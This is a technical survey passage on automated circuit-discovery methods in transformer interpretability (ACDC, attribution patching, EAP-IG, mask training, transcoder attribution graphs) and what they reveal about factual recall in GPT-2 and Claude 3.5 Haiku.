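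The docstring circuit is in a four-layer model without MLP blocks. Given a Python function and the beginning of its documentation, the model must predict which argument the documentation describes next. Earlier heads find the argument just described in the function's definition, and two heads in the last layer copy the argument that follows it. With only eight heads left intact, the model chose the right argument 42 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the full model and 17 per cent by chance. Adding three more heads raised this to 58 per cent, so the original eight were not the whole mechanism.

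Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, converted all three circuits into lists of edges, with separate edges for queries, keys and values. The indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges in this form, the greater-than circuit 262 and the docstring circuit 37. These counts depend partly on choices about connections that the original studies did not specify. For the greater-than circuit, Conmy and colleagues left out many early connections that would otherwise have made up more than half of the edges.

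### Copying a name and extracting an attribute

Name movers and attribute-extracting heads both act at the last position, attend to an earlier token and raise the score of an answer. Path patching and direct logit attribution work equally well on both, and the warning about backups applies to attribute-extracting heads too. The S-inhibition heads also show that a pretrained model can select an answer by changing where later heads attend, as the selection account of factual recall requires. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes part of the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium as a general procedure for copying from a list of options.

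When a prompt lists the possible answers, each one has its own position. Mary and John are separate tokens, so moving attention from one to the other changes the answer. Basketball, the Lakers and the USA, however, are all encoded in the single vector at the end of "Kobe Bryant". Attention can select among them only if the relation determines which heads attend to Bryant, and Chughtai and colleagues found few such cases.

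The OV parts also differ. A name mover follows one rule, to output the name it attends to, and the test on isolated names can confirm this regardless of who Mary is. No such rule turns "Bryant" into "basketball". Either earlier layers have already added the sport to the vector, or the head's own weights contain the association. Leaving MLP blocks unexplained is therefore a much larger omission for facts than for names.

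Corrupting the prompt by replacing Bryant with a tennis player changes both the person's identity and the sport, so a large patching effect doesn't show which of the two a head passes on. It may be the identity, since heads in the greater-than circuit carry over the number and MLP blocks do the comparison. Measuring the heads' direct contributions to the logits can distinguish the two cases, as it did for the athletes in Pythia-2.8B.

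Unlike extraction, copying also works in both directions. If Mary and John swap places throughout the prompt, the same name movers output "John". But a head that produces "basketball" from Bryant's vector doesn't help the model get from a description back to Bryant. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A".

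## How algorithms search for circuits

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a long series of patching experiments, and after each one the researcher has to decide what to patch next. Conmy and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric. They then decide what the graph's nodes are, which could be heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons. Finally, they patch nodes and edges until they have removed as much of the model as they can without losing the behaviour. Search algorithms automate only the last step. They return a list of edges or nodes, and people still have to work out what the parts do.

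### Removing edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the main algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts from the whole graph and removes every edge that makes little difference to the output. Removing an edge means that the receiving component gets the sender's output on the corrupted prompt. The algorithm measures the damage by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions P and the reduced graph's predictions Q:

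D(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Unlike the logit difference between two names, it also registers a change that affects all names equally. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Order the nodes from the output back to the input, and begin with the output.
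3. Remove one edge into the current node, run the reduced graph on the clean prompts, and compute the average divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then move on to the next node.

The algorithm measures each removal against the current graph, so small losses can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, it would accept 200 removals that each raise the divergence by 0.005, for a total increase of 1. The order in which it tests edges can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues noticed when they searched for induction heads.

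Two components that can replace each other cause a further problem. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads both write 1 and the output is

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

where a and b are what the heads write. Setting a to zero leaves the output at 1, so ACDC removes that head. Setting b to zero as well lowers the output to 0, so the second head stays. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and the order of the search decides which head it contains. Backup heads create a similar redundancy in GPT-2 small. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search that takes interactions between components into account.

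### How much of a known circuit ACDC recovers

On the indirect-object task, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. The run took 8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, though runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. On the greater-than task, another run kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to the circuit researchers had traced by hand.

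Both runs avoided false positives but left out much of the known circuits. When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold for indirect objects to 0.00398, the search kept 443 edges. The resulting circuit included the negative name movers and some heads that the manual study does not mention. The search may have included those heads wrongly, or the manual study may have missed them.

Conmy and colleagues compared settings across a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they recorded the share of the known circuit's edges that the search kept and the share of all other edges that it kept by mistake. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect search and about 0.5 for guessing. The table shows how this area for ACDC depends on what the search minimised and what it put in place of a removed edge. The last two rows are for tiny transformers that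 researchers compiled from a known program, and KL divergence does not apply to these models.

| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompt | Task's own metric, corrupted prompt | KL divergence, zeros | Task's own metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Compiled: proportion of x's in a list | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
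| Compiled: reversing a list | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

No column is best in every row. Replacing activations with zeros recovers the compiled programs perfectly, but when the search minimises KL divergence, it does worse than using activations from corrupted prompts on all three language tasks. The run that found 68 correct edges for greater-than used the task's own metric. Taken over all thresholds, searching with that metric does no better than guessing on this task, so the run's success depended on a well-chosen threshold.

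The task's own metric performs poorly partly because the search can raise it well above the full model's value. Removing a negative name mover increases the logit difference, so a search that maximises this difference discards such heads at every threshold. Some circuits for identifying indirect objects reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Conmy and colleagues also tried to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but the value varied between 1.5 and 5.0 during one such run.

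The docstring circuit shows why agreement with an earlier circuit is not enough. With a threshold of 0.095, ACDC returned 34 edges that closely matched the 37 in the circuit traced by hand. But the full model has an average logit difference of 0.48 on this task, while ACDC's circuit alone gives −1.7 and the hand-traced one gives −1.6, so both favour a wrong argument. A lower threshold raised the logit difference to 0.58 but produced a much larger circuit, with 258 edges. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that circuits traced by hand probably include superfluous edges and omit important ones, which limits what any comparison with them can establish.

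### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs about one run of the model for every edge it considers, which is expensive for GPT-2 small and prohibitive for much larger models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. A gradient gives the slope of the metric L with respect to an activation, so multiplying the slope by the size of the change predicts the effect of patching. For an edge with value e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, the score is

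(e′ − e)ᵀ ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it would be exact if L were linear in e. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes the score for every edge, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top k. A component's input is the sum of the edges that lead into it, so all those edges share the same gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore supply everything the formula needs, however many edges there are.

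EAP did better than ACDC on two of the three language tasks, measured by the area under the same kind of curve, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. It is odd that an approximation to patching should outperform a search based on real patching, so Syed and colleagues checked how good the approximation was. On the docstring task, which uses a model small enough to patch every edge, the estimated and real effects had an R² of only 0.27. The slope of the best-fitting line suggested that EAP overestimates effects by a factor of about two. In the worst cases, the metric changed steeply at first as the researchers moved an edge from its clean to its corrupted value, and then levelled off, whereas the estimate extends the initial slope to the corrupted value. All the outliers they examined were edges that come straight from the embeddings.

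A ranking can still be useful despite such errors, because it only has to separate a few important edges from thousands that hardly matter. An important edge usually stays near the top even if EAP overestimates its effect by a factor of two. For indirect objects, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. R² also depends heavily on a few extreme points, such as the edges from the embeddings. These comparisons used a manually traced circuit as the reference rather than actual patching effects, so EAP could match it well without estimating those effects accurately.

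Syed and colleagues also combined ranking with precise measurement. On the docstring task, they used EAP to discard edges and then ran ACDC on the rest. This recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone.

Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can closely match a known one and still be completely unfaithful. On the indirect-object task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the hand-traced circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0 per cent, compared with 51 per cent on the greater-than task. Some edges matter far more than others, so a circuit with nearly all the right nodes can fail if it lacks an important edge. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits remained completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

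### Averaging the gradient along a path

The gradient on the clean prompt can be zero even when patching has a large effect. Suppose the metric is min(x, 1), where x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the metric is flat at x = 3, so its gradient is 0. The EAP score is then (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, as if the edge had no effect. The redundant heads in the tiny transformer have the same problem. When both write 1, a small change in either has no effect, so a gradient method drops both, while ACDC keeps one.

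Integrated gradients, a technique that researchers had developed to measure the importance of input tokens or pixels, avoids this by averaging the gradient over points between the two values. Dividing the path from 0 to 3 into six equal parts and taking the midpoint of each gives:

| x | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of min(x, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

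The average gradient is 2/6, or 1/3. Multiplied by the distance of 3, this gives 1, exactly the change that patching produces.

Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP to obtain EAP-IG. The score of the edge from u to v is

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ_k ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, z_v is the receiver's input, z and z′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. The sum uses the end of each step instead of the midpoint. With m = 5, the points in the example would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the average gradient would be 1/5, and the edge would score 0.6. That is too low, but it is enough for the edge to be noticed. With m = 1, the only point is the clean prompt and the method reduces to EAP.

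The example simplifies EAP-IG, which blends the embeddings of the two prompts and lets the model compute everything else. A component inside the network may therefore not move in a straight line from its clean to its corrupted value, so the average gradient may not give the right total for a single edge. A variant by another group blends the component's own outputs instead. It is slower because it processes the layers one at a time, and Hanna and colleagues found its circuits about equally faithful.

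They used five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, but still far less than ACDC. Three steps would have been enough on the tasks they tested. Averaging two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, worked nearly as well, and EAP-IG was better on only one of six tasks. In the example, this shortcut gives an average gradient of 1/2 and a score of 1.5. The success of such a rough average suggests that averaging helps mainly because it avoids missing important edges altogether.

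EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, which EAP cannot. EAP takes gradients on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model's predictions are being compared with themselves, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and every gradient is zero. EAP-IG takes gradients on blends of the two prompts, where the divergence is not zero.

The circuit also depends on how a method selects edges from their scores. Taking the top k edges can leave components with no input from the circuit or no path to the output, and pruning these may remove much of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore built their circuits backwards from the output. At each step, they added the edge with the highest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit.

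EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on the six tasks when both methods used the task's own metric. On the greater-than task, EAP-IG's faithfulness was about 0.1 higher at the smaller circuit sizes. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching effects quickly exceeded 0.8.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from usually being better at identifying the 50 most important edges. Its scores also correlated above 0.8 with the real effects on every task. However, its total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with real patching. These weaknesses matter little because most edges are irrelevant to any given task, so their order hardly affects the circuit.

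Later methods try to improve the estimate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing the output's score back through the network and dividing it among the components that contributed. This method, called relevance patching, needs the same three passes as attribution patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on indirect objects, the ordinary gradient was practically useless, with a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, while relevance patching reached 0.956. Another variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight path of EAP-IG with one that adapts to the model, which takes about twice as much computation.

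### Training a mask

An algorithm can also adjust all components at once instead of scoring them separately. Subnetwork probing gives each component a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, that mixes its clean output with its corrupted one. In the version that Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuits, training minimises

KL divergence + λ × (a measure of how many components remain)

and at the end the algorithm rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The weight λ does the job of ACDC's threshold, and the researchers tried 32 values between 0.01 and 250. With KL divergence and corrupted prompts, subnetwork probing recovered the three language circuits slightly less well than ACDC, with areas of 0.937, 0.806 and 0.823. In principle, joint training could reveal that two components can replace each other, but in the tiny transformer it also found only one of the two heads, along with several superfluous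 nodes.

Searching by optimisation risks constructing circuits that the model does not have. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a network's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original network's predictions. A sound method should find very little. Subnetwork probing made some progress on the shuffled network, especially when zeros replaced the removed outputs, so it may be somewhat prone to constructing such circuits.

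*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) trains masks on edges as well as nodes and pushes them towards a chosen sparsity. A typical run takes about 45 minutes on GPT-2. On CodeLlama-13B, finding one circuit took around 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, or about 1,100 processor-hours.

### Distinguishing token positions

The methods described so far usually treat an edge as the same edge at every token position. This is a poor fit for attribute extraction, which involves two particular positions, the subject's last token and the end of the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors caused by adding scores across positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 at another ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at both, even though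 the first edge's strongest effect is larger.

To measure the effect of cancellation, they ranked GPT-2 small's edges for the indirect-object task with and without it. Of the top 1 per cent of edges, 17.1 per cent differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent when they used the same ranking method on different parts of the data. Overestimating edges with small effects at many positions changed the top 1 per cent by a similar amount.

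Haklay and colleagues extend EAP to edges that cross positions. They replace a head's value, key or query vector with its corrupted version, recompute what the head writes, and multiply the change by the gradient. This calculates the effect on attention exactly and approximates only what happens afterwards. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-blind ones and were about as faithful. Part of the difference in size comes from how they count edges, since an edge in a position-blind circuit has to be present at every position.

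When prompts differ in length, the fifth token may belong to the subject in one and the relation in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this problem with a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas. For factual prompts, a single span for the subject would still be too coarse. Geva and colleagues found that the subject's last token matters most, and summing over the whole name would hide that.

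### Learning how to search

All these methods start again from nothing for every new task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single policy by reinforcement learning to find circuits in GPT-2 small for many tasks. The policy first receives the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step, it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 of them, remove all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the increase in

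w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, T − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is the circuit's faithfulness and T is a target for that task. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a heavy penalty that applies only when faithfulness drops below the target. Here f is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence from the full model, divided by the divergence when every edge is cut.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve tasks, four variants each of the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks, and tested it on seven others. The table compares it with ACDC and EAP-IG on four tasks. Each cell gives the number of edges, with the faithfulness in brackets, and runs are forward passes of the model. The target faithfulness was 0.9. For ACDC and EAP-IG, the table shows the smallest circuit that reached the target, or the best result if no circuit did.

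| Task | ACDC | ACDC runs | EAP-IG | Policy | Policy runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 19,940 | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) | 2,448 |
| Country to capital | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.92) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on most tasks, and EAP-IG used by far the least compute, since it needs only a handful of passes to score all the edges. The policy falls between the two. Khadka claims no overall saving, because training the policy took about 600,000 runs. ACDC averaged about 8,300 runs across the ten tasks compared and the policy about 2,500, so the policy would save runs overall only after roughly 100 tasks. For each task outside the training set, such as capitals, the policy needed another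 40,000 runs of training to reach the figures in the table, which is more than ACDC needed for any of those tasks.

Between 30 and 50 per cent of the edges the policy kept would be missing from a circuit of the same size built from the edges EAP-IG scored highest. On nine of ten tasks, the policy's circuits were at least as faithful as circuits built that way. But the policy can't recover an edge that EAP-IG has already discarded, so Khadka left out induction, for which a faithful circuit would have required about 16,000 candidate edges.

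### What the search takes as given

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, collect thirteen search methods in one software library. Eleven of them require a corrupted version of every prompt. The other two are IBCircuit, which trains a mask to preserve performance while limiting the information that passes through, and contextual decomposition, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the network. Seth and colleagues think the need to write suitable pairs of original and corrupted prompts is the main reason circuit searches have mostly kept to a few standard tasks.

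The input pairs also limit which components a search can find. If factual prompts differ only in the subject, the search misses components that process only the relation. Likewise, if lists have different tokens in the same positions, it misses components that depend only on position. ACDC could find these position-dependent components in the compiled transformers only after Conmy and colleagues scrambled the position information as well.

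The choice of nodes also affects what a search can find. One head in the docstring model does different jobs at two positions, but ACDC could not reveal this because its graph did not separate positions. Finer nodes can separate such jobs but make the graph larger. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares the computation required by EAP-IG and by a method that infers connections between neurons. Which method needs less depends on how many locations the researcher includes.

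Most of these methods also optimise or estimate the score that researchers later use to judge the result. ACDC feeds corrupted values into the edges it removes while keeping the divergence from the full model low, and a faithfulness test then corrupts the edges outside the finished circuit in the same way. Testing on new prompts can show whether the circuit fits only the search prompts, but not whether the score measures the right thing. Hanna and colleagues encountered this problem on a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits based on actual patching effects never reached full faithfulness. The researchers warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have reached it by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

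Khadka's policy is rewarded directly for its faithfulness score, so the study adds three checks. Ablating the circuit destroyed the behaviour, which is useful evidence that the behaviour depends on the circuit. Random circuits of the same size were completely unfaithful, but this check is easy to pass because a random selection will probably miss some indispensable edge. The policy's circuits also contained most of the components that earlier studies had named. The strength of that evidence depends on the circuit's size. For predicting "he" or "she" after a name, the policy found all seven known components before any extra training, but its circuit had 628 edges in a graph of only 158 nodes, enough to include most of the model's heads.

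## What automated circuits say about factual recall

Most standard test cases for search algorithms ask the model to copy or compare something in the prompt. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, instead used ACDC on prompts that require recall, such as "The official language of France is". They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium and searched for one circuit per type of fact. To remove an edge e, they replace the sender's contribution with zero, and they score the edge by the log probability that the right answer loses:

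S(e) = log P(French | current graph) − log P(French | current graph without e)

If the score is below a threshold, which they set at 0.02, 0.01 or 0.005, the edge stays out.

Zero ablation removes information about the relation as well as the subject, so this search has to keep the components that process "official language", unlike a search that corrupts only the subject. Zero ablation also carries the usual risk that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the task. An edge that makes "French" less likely gets a negative score, so the finished circuit will tend to lack heads that suppress the right answer, as in searches that maximise a logit difference.

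### Circuits for types of fact

Yao and colleagues measured how often the right answer was among the top ten predicted tokens. They searched for circuits using facts that the full model mostly got right by this measure, then tested the circuits on other facts of the same type.

| Type of fact | Edges in circuit | Full model, search facts | Circuit, search facts | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
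|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour of the inside of a fruit | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of 14 types | – | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

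Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every type of test fact. The circuit did better than the full model on several types, which Yao and colleagues attribute to noise from the components outside it. A more specific explanation would be that the search, because its score is one-sided, discards anything that works against the right answer.

Some of these test sets are small. The dataset has 24 countries with official languages, and an even split leaves at most 12 for testing, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.75 amounts to about seven countries. The zeros for capitals are also hard to reconcile with another count in the paper, in which GPT-2 Medium has the right answer in its top ten for all 24 capitals. A difference in prompts or sampling may explain this.

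The top-ten criterion is also too lenient to show that a circuit selects the right attribute. A circuit that always promoted the ten most common official languages, regardless of the country, would often pass.

### The heads that recall "French"

Yao and colleagues look more closely at the circuit for France. They distinguish mover heads, which attend from the last position to the subject, from relation heads and mixed heads, much as Chughtai and colleagues do. At the last position, "French" first becomes the top token under the logit lens after the MLP in layer 17. This MLP has incoming edges from L14H13, a relation head whose output decodes to "language", and from L14H7, a mover head that attends to "France".

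Yao and colleagues conclude that L14H7 extracts the attribute, as Geva and colleagues proposed. The head's output already decodes to "French" and contributes directly to the final prediction, and "France" has almost no probability at the last position in any of these layers. They therefore reject, for this head, the explanation from some earlier studies that mover heads carry the subject itself to the last position, where a later MLP block turns "France" into "French". But "French" is a poor test word, because a vector that merely identifies France might well score highly for "French" too. An athlete's sport would separate the two explanations better.

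Removing a mover head from the circuit made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, so other components evidently still favoured languages. Removing a relation head made "a" and "that" more likely. This fits the additive account, in which one contribution supplies the category and another favours the right member of it. If the relation head mainly directed attention towards the right attribute, other facts about France, such as "Paris", might have replaced "French". However, the result comes from one prompt, and "a" is a likely continuation of that sentence anyway.

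The circuit also contains a possible case of selection. L14H7 depends mainly on L7H14, an earlier relation head whose output decodes to language names such as "Arabic". L7H14 also appears in the circuit for official currencies. Yao and colleagues suspect that L7H14 activates the mover head, but say this needs further investigation. Path patching into L14H7's query alone would show whether L7H14 changes how strongly L14H7 attends to France.

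An editing experiment gives more direct evidence about what mover heads read. Before the edit, L15H3 attended to "Controller" in "Platform Controller Hub was created by" and wrote "controller". After a ROME edit added the right answer at the subject's position, the same head wrote "Intel". The head's output therefore depends on what earlier layers put into the subject's vector, which both the selection account and the additive account require. However, a head that simply copies the strongest content of that vector would behave the same way. The edit also affected more than one fact, since the edited model tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

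Failures of recall can also involve mover heads. For the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and the wrong answer "Malaysian" gained support in the earlier layers, and the mover head L15H10 then extracted "Malaysian". Geva and colleagues had studied only correct completions.

### How recall circuits form during training

If extraction is a distinct step, a model might learn it separately from the facts themselves. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 models on biographies of 50,000 people, most of them fictional and the rest celebrities with invented attributes. At successive checkpoints, they used EAP-IG to find the circuits that recalled a person's city, field of study or employer.

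They measured how concentrated a circuit was by its entropy:

H = −Σ_e P(e) log P(e)

where P(e) is an edge's share of the total importance score. Four equally important edges have an entropy of 1.39. If one edge has 97 per cent of the importance and the other three have 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, with the change after seven epochs in GPT-2 Small and four in GPT-2 Medium. Ou and colleagues call the first period formation and the second optimisation.

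During formation, mover heads in GPT-2 increased from almost none while relation heads declined, mainly in the middle and deeper layers. The mix of heads then stayed stable while recall kept improving. The researchers imposed circuit layouts from different checkpoints on GPT-2 Small throughout training. Layouts from after the transition eventually performed 54 per cent better on average than layouts from before it. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers first learn to extract attributes and the lower layers then enrich their representations of people.

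The second half of this conclusion is an inference. A stable layout doesn't rule out that recall could also improve because the heads' own weights improve. For the first half, Ou and colleagues use Geva and colleagues' account to explain the changes. They identify mover heads by Chughtai and colleagues' tenfold rule, which doesn't show whether the relation influences a head.

The search method may also account for part of the decline in relation heads. The corrupted prompts change only the person and the metric is a logit difference, so a relation head that promotes all cities equally has no effect on the metric. At the start of training, the model hasn't learned the invented facts, so there is little real signal. As it learns them, edges that carry information about the person score higher and can displace others from a circuit of fixed size.

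For GPT-2 Medium, Ou and colleagues kept 20,000 of 231,877 edges to retain over 70 per cent of performance, many more than the 573 edges in the largest circuit that Yao and colleagues had earlier reported for the same model. The two studies used different facts, metrics and search methods, so their edge counts are weak evidence of how much of a model factual recall requires.

One result more directly supports a division between shared machinery and stored facts. Circuits found with rare facts worked about as well on frequent facts as circuits found with frequent facts. Circuits found with frequent facts did poorly on rare ones. The model apparently uses similar circuits for both kinds of fact but has learned less about rarely mentioned people.

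*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) examined OLMo-7B at 40 points during its original training and again after training finished. It used Information Flow Routes, a method that works backwards from the predicted token and keeps only components whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. The method needs no corrupted prompts or ablations, so it takes little enough compute to run on dozens of checkpoints of a large model. But it doesn't test how removing a component would affect the answer.

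The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads active across whole sentences rose from 94 to 233, heads specific to a relation's answers from 8 to 78, and heads specific to the answers to single facts from 11 to 99. All 32 MLP blocks were active throughout, and their roles changed less than the heads' did. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks may form a stable backbone while attention adapts. They also point out that a block may look general only because it contains many neurons, and that they used a stricter activity threshold for blocks than for heads.

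The heads specific to single facts changed most. Of those found in either the last intermediate checkpoint or the final model, only about a fifth appeared in both. But much of the training happened between the two, since the checkpoint had been trained on 838 billion tokens and the final model on about 2.7 trillion. The category is also sensitive to noise, because a head can qualify by contributing to one answer token of one fact. These figures are therefore weak evidence that facts move from head to head during training, and they don't show what any head wrote.

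### Replacing MLP blocks with features

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks does not explain what is inside each block. Using single neurons as nodes does not help much, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train additional networks to express activations as combinations of features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Only a few features are active at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses such features as the nodes of causal graphs.

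Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, obtain their features from a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder, the more common tool, reconstructs an activation from itself. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output, so it can take the block's place. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the vector x at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

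a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the block's real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Only about a hundred are active at each token position.

The replacement is imperfect. In an 18-layer model, replacing the MLP blocks with the largest transcoder left the top prediction unchanged for half of the test prompts, which excluded those the model got wrong or answered with over 80 per cent confidence. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes that supply the difference between the original blocks' output and the features' output. If a block writes 5.0 in some direction and the features account for 4.2, an error node supplies the remaining 0.8. Error nodes have no incoming edges and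 no interpretation, so the explanation stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues also copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run.

With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues note that the substitute and the model could still use different mechanisms, and they check this by changing features and comparing how both respond.

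An attribution graph then connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st adds up all the linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the OV parts of attention heads. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Pruning reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent.

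### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model. The model completes one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The model might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first retrieve Texas and then its capital.

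The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activated it, and grouped features with similar meanings and roles. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote capitals in general. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features in the original model to negative multiples of their usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals. Yao and colleagues saw similar outcomes when they removed a mover head or a relation head in GPT-2 Medium, although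 the models, nodes and type of intervention were different.

The swapping experiment tests the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the "California" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce this result, so the model must be able to use its representation of the state to find the capital. Similar swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed stronger activation.

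Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because their procedure holds activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer, and the direct effects before that layer must therefore match the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento", which the procedure does not fix. They also estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

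Yao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still answer some two-step questions when the prompt left out the words for the first step. For example, naming a person and asking for "the official currency", without mentioning the person's home country, could be enough. A correct answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that the model followed both steps, and the swap in Claude is much stronger evidence.

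### Why a head attended to the subject

Attribution graphs show what information attention moved, but not why a head attended to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as capturing the OV parts of heads while ignoring the QK parts. In one of their examples, where the model has to form an acronym, the word "National" has little influence in the graph. They suspect it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns.

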